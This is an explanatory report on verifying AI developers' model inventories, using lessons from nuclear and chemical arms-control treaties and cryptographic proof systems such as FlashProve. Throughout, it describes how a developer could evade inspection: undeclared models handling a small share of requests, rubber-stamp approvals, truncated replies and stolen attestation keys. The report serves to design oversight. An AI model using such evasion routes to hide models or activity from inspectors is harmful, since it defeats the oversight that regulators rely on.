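- The schedules list whole families of chemicals, including every combination of certain groups of atoms. The OPCW's *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019), from the body that runs the inspections, reports its scientific advisers' recommendation not to rely solely on registry numbers to decide what the schedules cover. Registry numbers resemble file fingerprints in this respect, since a slight variant has a different one.

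Fixed lists go out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and its members first amended its schedules of chemicals 22 years later, in 2019, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). An AI rule would have to be revised much sooner to stay useful.

None of the possible units for AI is as convenient as plutonium is for nuclear weapons. Baker (2023) observes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation, and that obtaining them is the hardest part of making a bomb. Training runs come closest because they need so many chips, but a list of runs would leave out most of what an outsider wants to know.

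A declaration can use more than one unit. New START set separate limits on warheads (1,550), on deployed missiles and bombers (700), and on launchers and bombers whether deployed or not (800), so it counted overlapping parts of the same arsenal in three ways. A developer could likewise give each training run one entry that lists the number of files, each version that anyone has used, and the sites where each version runs. In the example, the entry would contain all three numbers (1, 355 and 15), and an inspector who found a 356th file would know that something was wrong.

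A breakdown by site makes a false declaration easier to expose. Baker points out that if Russia reports how many missiles it has at each base, a visit to a single base can expose a lie. If it reports only a national total, inspectors would have to know about many of its bases to catch the lie. In the same way, "three versions in each of these five data centres" is easier to disprove than "15 copies".

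### What each model is doing

A declaration must also record how the company uses each version. New START made a basic distinction of this kind between deployed and non-deployed launchers. A launcher was deployed if it held a missile and was not for testing or training. When a Trident submarine's 24 missiles were removed for a long overhaul, its launch tubes became non-deployed until the crew reloaded them.

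The treaty set no limit on the number of spare, or "non-deployed", missiles, but it allowed them only at certain kinds of facility, and each side had to tell the other where they were. A spare missile at an unlisted site was a violation. The stored files of a powerful model call for similar treatment, because they are easier to put to use than a spare missile.

For AI models, two categories would be too few. A declaration would need at least five.

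| Category | What belongs in it | What the entry should add |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Weights that nobody is running or training | Where the files are and who can load them |
| In training | Weights that a training run is still changing | When the run began and how much computing it has used |
| Used by staff | Models that answer employees' requests | Which teams use them and which safeguards are on |
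| Agent with internal access | Models that act on the company's own systems | Which systems they can change and who approves the changes |
| Offered to outsiders | Models that customers, partners or testers can use | Which version they get and since when |

The rules must also specify when a model enters each category. New START tied such moments to physical events. A missile began to count when it first left the factory, a silo when workers first installed and closed its door, and a bomber when its airframe first came out of the building. The start of a large training run is roughly this kind of event, but giving staff access for the first time may involve no more than a change to a permissions file, so the declaration would have to rely on the company's logs for that date.

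Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for the six weeks before its announcement, while the company was still developing the model. A developer in that position who had to choose one category would presumably choose "in training", which is as true as "used by staff" but sounds less alarming. Developers must therefore list a model in every category that applies.

If engineers gave staff a newer checkpoint every week, one entry for the model would be enough, provided that the company recorded the date of each replacement and any change in safeguards or access. Separate entries for each checkpoint would add little except length. If the fourth checkpoint could edit training code and the third could not, the model would move into the agent category that week.

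The second test is harder. A company might sell customers a small model for writing code. No employee uses the model directly, and it has no permission to access the company's systems. But an internal agent calls it hundreds of times a day and puts the code the model writes into the training pipeline. The company could truthfully list the model as "offered to outsiders" and leave out this internal use.

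To close this gap, the agent category would have to cover any model whose output reaches internal systems without a person's approval, whichever program delivers it. That would include some harmless models, such as one that only tidies the wording of error messages. To tell these models from the rest, an inspector would have to read the company's code and logs, which the company will be reluctant to show. New START accepted the same kind of overcount for a similar reason when it treated conventional warheads as nuclear.

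The developer could also use the phrase "without a person's approval" to keep the small model out of the agent category, by having an engineer click "approve" on changes that nobody reads. The entry should therefore also state how many changes each reviewer approves in a day.

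## The first declaration and its updates

Suppose a regulator visits a developer in October and finds a powerful model she has never heard of. If the developer has never declared anything, it can tell her that it finished the model last week and was about to report it, and she has no earlier declaration to check that against. But if the developer gave her what it said was a full list on 1 June and must report every new model within five days, she can show that the June list was false with a training log from May that includes the model.

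That first full list is the baseline. A developer can lie in its baseline, but it has to choose the lie before it knows what evidence will turn up, and every later report has to be consistent with it. The updates record models added and removed, so, as with a shop's stock records, the opening list plus additions minus removals should equal what the developer has today. Nuclear safeguards use the same sum. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the itemised list that a nuclear facility must send the IAEA, which gives the type, quantity, form and location of all the facility's material and any changes since the last report. The agency compares this list with its inspectors' findings.

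### The INF Treaty's baseline

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged their first data when they signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. They then had almost six months to find their mistakes before the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. In May, they exchanged notes correcting errors in the site diagrams, according to the treaty history in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. Each side handed over an updated list on 1 June. The figures below come mostly from the official history of the inspections, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts.

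| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sites declared | 31 | 130 |
| Missiles declared | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers declared | 289 | 825 |
| All declared items, including support equipment | 2,332 | 5,439 |
| Baseline inspections by the other side | 31 | 114 |
| Missiles eliminated by May 1991 | 846 | 1,846 |

The lists gave each site's position to the second of latitude and longitude, or within about 30 metres. They also gave the length, diameter and weight of every type of missile. Inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a listed item, so exaggerating a missile's length would have kept them out of smaller buildings. To prevent this, a US Navy commander, John Williams, took a team to six Soviet sites to measure one missile, launcher and piece of equipment of each type, chosen at random. Other American inspectors then used his figures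 as their standard.

The baseline inspections had to take place between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect. American teams inspected 129 of the 130 Soviet sites and set up a permanent post at the last one, the Votkinsk missile plant, instead. Vladimir Medvedev, who ran the Soviet inspectorate, said in an interview quoted by the Federation of American Scientists that a team named the site it wanted to inspect only after landing in the country. The host country then had nine hours to get the team there. The inspections occupied nearly the whole American inspection agency, and at times fewer than 15 of its 120 staff were in Washington, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Logistical Infrastructure*.

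The inspectors recorded 7,681 items, 90 fewer than the combined total in the two declarations. Teams were already destroying missiles that summer, so some items may have been destroyed before the inspectors counted them. Alternatively, one of the figures may be wrong.

After the baseline, each side updated all its data every six months. It also had 48 hours to report destroying a missile or finishing a move, and no move could take longer than 25 days. The treaty allowed missiles only at listed sites or in transit between them. A satellite photograph of a single missile anywhere else could therefore expose a violation, even if nobody knew how many missiles the country had.

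By May 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles, exactly the number on the June 1988 lists. The match is good evidence that the lists were correct but much weaker evidence that they were complete, because a missile left off the lists would not have changed the total. General Roland Lajoie, who led the American inspectors, said that a visit gave more confidence about "that particular site" but that this was "not an anytime/anywhere regime".

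Several of these features would suit AI models. A developer's list of permitted storage sites should include those that no longer hold models, as the American list did with former missile sites, so that inspectors can check that they are empty. A correction period would also help, since a developer's first list will contain honest errors. But the developer should have to submit corrections for a site before it knows that inspectors are coming. Otherwise, it could wait to see what they found and call any discrepancies mistakes.

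The size rule would not carry over, because engineers routinely split a model's weights into many small files. The nine hours would not carry over either, because that is too short to empty a missile base but long enough to move a model to another data centre. Inspectors who visited a developer's sites one after another could find a correct list at each and still miss a model that was always at a different site. The developer would have to finalise the lists for all its sites at the same moment, before the first visit.

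### New START's running record

New START began in much the same way. The two sides exchanged site diagrams within 45 days of signing and full data within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force in February 2011. The U.S. Department of Defense says each side then had to provide the complete database every six months. The treaty improved on a twice-yearly list mainly through the many reports made in between.

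Under New START, a country that took a missile out of its launcher, even for maintenance, had five days to tell the other side. It had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains that such notices helped each side follow missile movements by satellite. Advance notice is more useful than notice after the event because the recipient can arrange to watch. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counted 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications since February 2011, or about six notifications a day.

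Every missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier made of letters and numbers. Its owner could apply the identifier by any method but could never change it after reporting it. The United States planned to use its bombers' tail numbers. If a missile sat inside a canister or a silo, the owner had to repeat the identifier where inspectors could read it. Under the earlier START treaty, change notices had to include identifiers only for missiles on mobile launchers, according to the U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol*.

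An inspector who reads a missile's number can look it up in the database. If the number isn't there, the missile is undeclared. If the database lists the missile at another base, its owner has moved it without reporting it. If she has already read the same number on a different missile, one of the two is probably a secret missile with a copied number. A country that wanted to hide a few missiles would therefore have to keep them away from everywhere inspectors might visit.

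Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at operating bases and eight at other sites, such as storage depots and former bases, where inspectors also checked that nothing undeclared was present. Both sides used all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. A small quota can still deter lying if the inspected side doesn't know where the inspectors will go. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching at least one false entry.

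Russia stopped sending updates in 2023, three years before the treaty expired, which provides some evidence of what they contributed. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department complains that without the twice-yearly figures it "lacks a Treaty baseline" for judging Russia's warhead numbers. The department was still highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limit in 2024, but it could not rule out a small excess. Without declarations, outsiders watching AI companies might be in a similar position, since they could probably spot a new data centre but not an additional model running in an existing one.

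Notifications and quotas would transfer to AI without much trouble. A developer could give notice before a large training run or before staff get access to a new model, and inspectors could choose a fixed number of entries to check each year.

A computer can calculate a unique identifier for a model from its weights, so nobody can remove the identifier. But every copy of the weights produces the same identifier, so it can't distinguish between copies or reveal that a thief has made an extra one. Further training also changes the weights and therefore the identifier. A developer would need to give each model a permanent serial number and record a separate identifier under that number for every version.

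### Chemical weapons declarations

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country has 30 days after joining to declare the location and quantity of all its chemical weapons. It must also declare whether it has had a chemical weapons factory, or has sent or received any chemical weapons, at any time since 1 January 1946.

Eight countries declared stocks of chemical weapons. The OPCW announced in July 2023 that the last of these were gone and that it had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors could tell from the declared tonnage when the job was finished, as they could from the number of missiles declared earlier, 2,692. They could not tell from it whether a country had left agents out, and Syria's declaration later proved to have serious gaps.

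An AI baseline could also use the same kind of cut-off date, with the developer declaring every model above some threshold that it had trained since, say, the start of 2023, including those it had deleted. Inspectors can sample the buildings and contaminated soil that old chemical weapons factories leave behind, but a deleted model leaves only records, most of which the developer controls.

### Fixing a list without showing it

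The parties to the treaties gave each other their lists. A developer may be unwilling to do that if the list would reveal its research plans, but a developer that keeps its list private can change it before anyone asks to see it. The developer can instead hand over a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes the list's content without revealing it.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value, or hash. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash is always 256 bits, or 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one weight in a model gives a completely different one. The function's designers also intended it to be infeasible to recover a file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

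The last property, that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, matters most here. Without it, a dishonest developer could prepare two such files in advance, commit to the hash they share and later show whichever was convenient. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI Amsterdam produced two different PDF files with the same hash under an older function, SHA-1. A record that has to last for decades should therefore use two unrelated hash functions, in case one of them fails.

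A developer could hash each model and send the inspector a list of the hashes, but the list would reveal how many models the developer had and when it changed each one. A Merkle tree commits the developer to the whole list with a single hash, called the root. To compute the root, the developer hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left.

### A ledger of four models

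Suppose a developer has four models on 1 June. Each entry in its ledger contains the model's serial number, the hash of its weights file, a description, a date and a long random number. The random number stops outsiders from discovering the description by hashing likely ones until one matches. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to two characters.

| Entry | Description | Hash of the entry |
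|---|---|---|
| A | Sold to customers and used by staff | 3f |
| B | Helpful-only version of A, used by safety researchers | 91 |
| C | In training | c4 |
| D | Stored, not in use | 0b |

To commit, the developer joins 3f and 91 and hashes the result, which gives 7e. It does the same with c4 and 0b, which gives a2, and then with 7e and a2, which gives the root, 58. It sends the inspector "58, four entries", which is all she knows about the models, and she files the message with the date.

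On 1 July the developer adds a model, E, whose entry has the hash e7. The developer joins the old root, 58, to e7 and hashes them to get a new root, d3, then sends her d3 and e7. She can check d3 by joining her own copy of 58 to e7 and hashing them herself. If the developer had secretly changed entry B in the meantime, the first four entries would no longer produce 58, and her result would not match the new root she was sent.

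On 1 August the developer retires model D by deleting its weights. It must keep D's entry, because deleting it would change the root and lose the history. The developer instead adds a sixth entry, F, that reads "D deleted on 1 August" and has the hash 1d. Joining e7 and 1d gives 4c, and joining 58 and 4c gives the latest root, b9. The inspector can again repeat the steps using the values she already holds and the new one.

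In September she asks to see entry 2. The developer gives her the full text of entry B, including its random number, and three hashes, 3f, a2 and 4c. She hashes the text herself and gets 91. Hashing 91 with 3f gives 7e, hashing that with a2 gives 58, and hashing that with 4c gives b9, which matches the root from August. The 58 also matches the root from June, so the entry has not changed since then. She learns nothing about the other models except their hashes. Each doubling of the list adds only one hash to the proof, so a ledger of a million entries needs about 20 hashes.

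### What the ledger proves

If the hash function is sound, the ledger proves that the developer has not altered any entry since committing to it. In the October visit, the developer could not add the strange model to the June list. If an employee leaks a weights file, investigators can hash it and look for the result among the entries, which the developer would have to open for them. If it isn't there, the developer can't claim that it had declared the file under a vague label. This check works only if the rules require an entry for that version, since even a trivial change to the weights produces a new hash.

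The ledger cannot prove that the list is complete. If the developer had a fifth model in June and left it out, every calculation above would still come out right. A ledger would help expose a missing model only occasionally, such as when a leaked file turns up.

The hash also cannot prove that a description is true. Entry D could read "stored, not in use" while the company's agents ran the model every night. The weights file behind an entry could even contain only random numbers. To test an entry, the inspector needs evidence linking the hash to a working model, such as a proof that the committed weights produced a particular output.

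A hash also can't show that a model has been deleted. Inspectors watched the INF missiles being crushed, burned or launched, and each missile could be destroyed only once. When model D is listed as "deleted", the inspector knows only that the developer reported this on 1 August, and a copy may remain on another disk.

A developer could cheat in two ways if the ledger were carelessly designed. It could keep two ledgers and send a different root to each regulator. The regulators can catch this by comparing roots, and since no one can learn anything about the entries from a root, the simplest remedy is to publish it. The developer could also fill one ledger with contradictory entries, such as one describing model C as stored and another describing it as used by staff, and open whichever is more convenient. The inspector should therefore choose which line to open, and the rules should allow only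 one current entry per model. A false entry would then be as likely to be caught as a false warhead count under New START.

### How often to update

AI models change too quickly for a twice-yearly list, which suited missiles because they take years to build. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If developers had to list the models in use on one day every six months, that day would fall within a given 42-day period only 23% of the time. With a list every three months, it would do so 46% of the time. A quarterly report on all the models used during the quarter would always include the model, but it might arrive after the announcement.

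Nuclear inspectors also face slow reports. Krawec notes that states make formal declarations once a year under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA extra information and access. Some material falls outside these obligations. A voluntary scheme lets states report quarterly or monthly so the agency can follow up sooner.

With a ledger, a developer can commit to its list much more often than anyone reads it. The root is always 32 bytes, whether it covers four entries or a million. The developer's own software could add an entry whenever someone trains, copies or loads a model, and send out a new root every night. Inspectors might open a few entries each quarter. The developer would have at most a day to alter an entry before committing to it, although the record would be accurate only if the software logged events accurately.

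A developer should send a readable notice of any change too important to wait for the next inspection. Reasonable candidates would be the first time staff get access to a new model, a model's first permission to change internal systems, the removal of safeguards outside a brief test, and the transfer of weights to a new site. New START's 48-hour deadline seems about right for most of these. A large training run takes weeks to prepare, so the developer could announce it in advance, and inspectors could then check whether the chips started work at the announced time.

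It would be enough to record checkpoints in the nightly ledger. Sending a notice for each one would be a mistake, because a company that saves hundreds in one training run could send far more than six notices a day, and the one that mattered would be easy to miss.

### The cost of starting late

A developer that makes its first declaration in 2028 has to reconstruct everything it did earlier. By then, the engineers who ran the early training may have left, and the company may have deleted their logs to save space. The developer in the previous section had 355 weight files from one training run and its offshoots. After ten such runs, it would have to trace 3,550 files, many with names that only one person understood.

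Dishonest developers gain the most from a late start. They can decide which old models to leave out, and no earlier declaration exists to contradict them. Hashes don't help much with these older models, because a hash committed in 2028 shows that a file existed by that date but not how long it had existed. A developer could present a model it had used secretly for two years as one it had just finished.

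Starting late was less of a problem for missile inspectors than it would be for inspectors of AI models. In 1988 the existing missiles were still at their bases or in depots, where inspectors could count them however late they began. Inspectors can also count the weights files that a company still has, but they would have to learn from its records which models had trained or tested which others.

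Baker argues for building an incomplete verification system early and closing its gaps later. He observes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range missiles, which mattered more to them. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected all of a country's nuclear facilities. An early baseline for AI could likewise cover only the largest training runs at first.

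A company could hash all its existing weights and logs now, before any law requires it, publish the root and keep the list private. At a gigabyte a second, a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes to hash. If a regulator later asked for a baseline, the company could open the old entries and show that they existed when it published the root. Its lawyers might well advise against making such a list, because a court could order the company to open it as evidence. A government that wanted early baselines could offer some protection, for example by waiving penalties for past reporting failures that the list honestly recorded.

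## Checking that a declared model is the one in use

New START's inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried without learning how the warheads worked. The inspectors chose a missile, and the host's crew showed them its front section, where the warheads sit. The crew could cover each warhead first, and the inspectors then counted the covered objects. If the host said that one of these objects was a non-nuclear part, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

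A count was enough to check that declaration because it gave only a number. An AI inventory is harder to check. Suppose a developer declares that model A answers every request from its coding agents. The developer could secretly send some of those requests to model X, a stronger model that isn't on the list. Both models run on the same chips and produce the same sort of text, and software can switch between them from one request to the next. The inspector therefore has to link particular pieces of work to particular weights, preferably without seeing the weights.

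Most research on this problem deals with cheating that saves an AI company money at its customers' expense. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the ways a company could do this, such as using a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely or allowing less time for reasoning. A developer hiding model X might be willing to pay extra to do so, in which case a check that only makes cheating expensive would not stop it.

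### Comparing answers

The simplest test needs no access to the company's computers. The inspector runs the declared model on a machine she trusts and records its answers to prompts she has chosen. She sends the same prompts to the system under test and measures how far its answers differ from the declared model's. Then she works out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University ran a test like this in summer 2024 on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. The test's median chance of detecting an altered model was 77% with about ten answers per prompt.

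The test takes few resources, but it works best when every answer comes from the wrong model. If only 2% do, the two sets of answers are almost the same, and Song considers substitution at low rates undetectable from the text alone. A developer could also learn to recognise test prompts and have model A answer them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) likewise calls judging a model by its output unreliable. Output tests could still expose a crude lie. If the system regularly solves problems that model A always fails on the trusted machine, model A is not producing those answers, or at least not alone.

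### Running requests again

An inspector with access to the company's records can check individual answers by repeating the computation:

1. The company's servers log each request with the answer, the settings and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. The developer commits to the log.
2. The inspector picks entries at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust loads the declared weights and checks their hash against the inventory.
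4. The computer runs the chosen requests again and reports only whether the answers match.

Checking a sampled request takes at most as much computing as running it again. It usually takes less, because a model can process a finished answer in one pass but has to generate a new one token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Checking one request in 1,000 would therefore add at most about 0.1% to the computing required.

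However, an honest rerun may give a different answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that this happens even at "temperature 0", where the model should always choose the most likely token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server changes the order of its additions depending on how many requests it is handling at once. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model chooses, and every later token may then differ.

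Engineers can write code that always adds in the same order, with reported slowdowns of almost nothing to about 20%. Alternatively, the test can tolerate small differences. TOPLOC, which the company Prime Intellect published in 2025, stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the largest numbers inside the model for every 32 tokens it generates. A checker who has the weights runs the answer through the model, recomputes those numbers and accepts the answer if they are close enough to the fingerprint. In the company's own tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

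DiFR, a 2025 method from Adam Karvonen and colleagues, can work from the tokens alone. The checker uses the same random seed as the server, which leaves very few tokens that an honest server could have chosen at each step. DiFR scored 300 tokens from a model whose weights had been cut to 4 bits as more suspicious than 300 from an unaltered one over 99.9% of the time. A different model would normally be easier to detect than a compressed copy of the declared one. These results do not show how well either method would detect a developer who had studied it and was trying to stay within its tolerance.

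Song rejects both methods for customers of closed models because the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed. An inspector could get around this if the developer let a trusted machine handle all three on the developer's premises. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes roughly this, with reruns on computers with no network connection. Only a few simple devices would need to be secure, for jobs such as hashing, comparing results and controlling what information leaves. Zero-knowledge proofs are its tentative fallback if they mature.

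The difficulty is building a computer that both sides trust. The developer will worry that it could leak the weights, and the inspector will worry that it was built to report a match every time.

### Attestation by secure chips

Some chips can sign a report on the software they are running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When a server starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the result with that key. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the software's hash with the hash of a program she has already reviewed. If that program also hashes the model's weights and includes the result in the report, she can look up the weights' hash in the inventory.

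Attestation adds little enough overhead to cover every request a server handles, so the inspector doesn't need to take samples. But Song objects that the inspector must instead trust the chip manufacturer, whose keys, firmware and defences against eavesdropping must all be secure. The method also works only on particular graphics chips, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which some leading developers use heavily.

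The developer's physical control of the servers is a bigger problem for an inspector. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security firm Synkhronix used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. In some cases they recovered secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. A developer with such a key could sign a report that a server was running model A when it was running model X. Seals and cameras around the servers would make attestation more convincing, although the inspector would then depend on those too.

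### Zero-knowledge proofs

The developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an inspector that the declared weights produce a given answer, without showing her the weights or asking her to trust any of its machines. This is possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it.

Most of a model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that table P, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), times table Q, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), equals table R, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The inspector picks two random numbers, such as 1 and 2. Multiplying Q by them gives (17, 23), and multiplying P by that gives (63, 143). Multiplying R by her two numbers also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, the last result would have been (63, 145), and the claim would have failed. For tables with 10,000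 rows and columns, her check needs about 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion for the full calculation.

Real proof systems extend this idea to the whole run and hide the numbers:

1. The developer converts the model to whole numbers, because the proof consists of exact equations, and commits to the weights.
2. For each request it records every intermediate result. It encodes the record so that an error in one place affects most of the others, then commits to that as well.
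3. Random challenges determine which parts and combinations it must open. The challenges come from hashing the commitments, so the developer cannot choose them and the inspector doesn't have to be present.
4. Extra random numbers mask the weights and the intermediate results.

The inspector has to trust the mathematics and her own copy of the checking program. The developer has to do a great deal of computing to make this possible.

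### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype of such a system, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-weight Meta model that anyone can download. The model is a "mixture of experts", meaning it uses only some of its weights, about 17 billion, for each token. FlashProve saves work by recording only the parts that ran, but it also proves that the model selected the right parts.

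The figures below come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of the technical report. The proofs ran on a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and each request was 1,024 tokens long.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once per model | 39 minutes |
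| Proving one request by itself | 58 seconds |
| Proving 24 requests together | 223 seconds, or about 9 seconds each |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof, without a graphics chip | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Chip time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

One commitment can cover 688,127 batches, according to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests. After that, the developer needs a new commitment to keep the weights hidden.

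Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that only one system before FlashProve had produced a proof for Maverick, and that it needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. 孙 adds that the proof was 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check. Some of the speedup must come from hardware, since the earlier system ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine much weaker than an H100.

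According to 孙, the 72 and 94 come from comparing the time to make a proof with the time eight H100s needed to read the same requests, without writing replies. Writing usually takes more chip time per token than reading, so when replies are long, the overhead should be a smaller share of the chip time for reading and writing combined.

FlashProve's designers proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, that their protocol hides the model's weights and has only a negligible chance of accepting a false statement. Pogorelec reports that the designers don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Mistakes in the proving program would matter less to an inspector than mistakes in the checking program, because a faulty prover should produce proofs that fail the check. The inspector could also use the slower checker written in Lean, which agreed with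 the fast one on every test proof.

### What FlashProve doesn't check

FlashProve would not yet work for the coding agents in the example. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, while a coding agent may read tens of thousands of tokens before it edits any code.

By default, each proof also covers only one token of the reply, showing that it was the declared model's top choice after the preceding text. Solberg notes that an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. According to 孙, turning this setting on made no measurable difference to proving time, so an inspector should insist on it.

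Companies often let their models choose at random among several likely tokens, which makes the text more varied. FlashProve doesn't check these random choices. Solberg also points out that a reply with its end cut off still passes as a shorter reply. A developer could therefore cut off a reply before the part where an agent did something the developer didn't want to explain, and the proof for the rest would be valid.

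The model in the proof may also differ from the model in use. FlashProve works on a whole-number version of the weights, while companies normally run models with rounded decimals. Solberg reports that the most likely next token differed between FlashProve's version and the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one test set and 9.4% in another. A developer could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version to its own staff, with some loss of quality.

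Delayed proofs are less of a problem for inspectors than for customers. FlashProve generates its proofs after the model has replied, so a customer may act on a tampered answer before finding out, whereas an inspector who visits every few months can wait for the proofs.

### Other proof systems

Solberg's own system, Sable, removes several of these limits. It proves whole replies, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped, and it handles up to 16,384 tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model, and a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. He intends the current version for models whose weights are already public, which excludes most models in an internal inventory.

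Song developed FlashProve-Next independently, despite its name. It checks the model in the form the company runs, proving a random selection of steps in each response and allowing each step a small rounding error. In tests on five models, it wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic. Song gives a complete proving time for only one full model. That time is 450 seconds, and the model has 0.6 billion weights, several hundred times fewer than Maverick.

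Under FlashProve-Next's default settings, a developer could alter just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still pass the check. Song chose these settings because common ways of saving money affect more than half. The settings would also catch a developer that sent whole requests to model X, but not one that used model X only for the few tokens where the agent makes an important decision. Lowering the undetected share from just under half to 10% raises the number of sampled steps from 315 to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work to produce.

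Another approach gives up some mathematical certainty for speed. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to all the intermediate results of a run and then reveals those along one path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, a small model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older zero-knowledge system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce its proof. The method relies on the assumption that different models produce measurably different intermediate results. The developer also has to reveal the weights along the path, so the method would suit occasional checks better than thousands of them.

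### How many requests to check

An inspector doesn't need to check every request. If a fraction *f* of all requests went to model X and she checks *n* at random, the chance that all of them went to model A is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Her chance of catching at least one that didn't is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If model X handled 2% of requests, checking 149 samples would give a 95% chance of catching it. If it handled 0.1%, the same chance would require 2,995 samples. The table applies FlashProve's measured speeds to these samples, assuming one H100 makes the proofs in batches of 24 and one computer checks them.

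| Share of requests sent to model X | Samples needed for a 95% chance | Time to prove | Time to check | Total size of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 26 minutes | 42 minutes | 2.8 GB |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.7 hours | 14 hours | 56 GB |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 77 hours | 141 hours | 563 GB |

These proofs would use little of the computing power of a company with hundreds of thousands of chips, even if proofs for a frontier model with long prompts took a hundred times as long as those for Maverick.

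The number of samples needed depends on the share of requests that went to model X and hardly at all on the total number of requests. Requiring the developer to prove one request in 1,000 would add computing time equal to roughly 7 to 9% of the time it takes to read the requests (72 ÷ 1,000 to 94 ÷ 1,000). A company that handles a billion requests a quarter would have to produce a million proofs, although about 3,000 would be enough to detect a 0.1% share. A fixed number of samples per quarter is therefore a better rule for large developers.

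Sampling is good at catching an undeclared model that the company relies on, but poor at catching one that handles a small percentage of requests, even if that use is serious. Suppose researchers sent only 500 requests to an undeclared helpful-only model in a year. Even if inspectors checked one request in every 1,000, their chance of including any of the 500 would be 39%.

Requests also differ in size. Model X might receive 0.1% of requests but write 20% of the text, because the company gives it the longest jobs. Inspectors should therefore make a request's chance of being selected proportional to the computing it used.

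The formula also assumes that every check of a swapped request fails. With FlashProve's default setting, a request that went to model X passes whenever model A would have chosen the same token. If the two models agree on four tokens out of five, only a fifth of the swapped requests in the sample would fail. With 2% of requests swapped, the inspector would then need 748 samples instead of 149.

False alarms could be a worse problem. Suppose an honest developer runs the 16-bit model and tries to prove one token from each of 2,995 requests with FlashProve's whole-number version. At the mismatch rates above, between 204 and 282 of the proofs would fail. If model X had handled 0.1% of requests, it would account for about three of the sample, and the inspector could not tell them from the false alarms. Even a test that wrongly flagged one honest request in 1,000 would produce about as many false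 alarms as real cases. The inspector would need a second, stricter check for flagged requests, such as rerunning the whole reply on a trusted machine.

### Who keeps the log

These calculations assume that the inspector samples from all requests. If the developer supplies the log and leaves out everything model X did, *f* is zero in the log, and the inspector has no chance of detecting model X however many entries she checks. Valid proofs for every entry would show only that model A can account for the work the developer chose to record.

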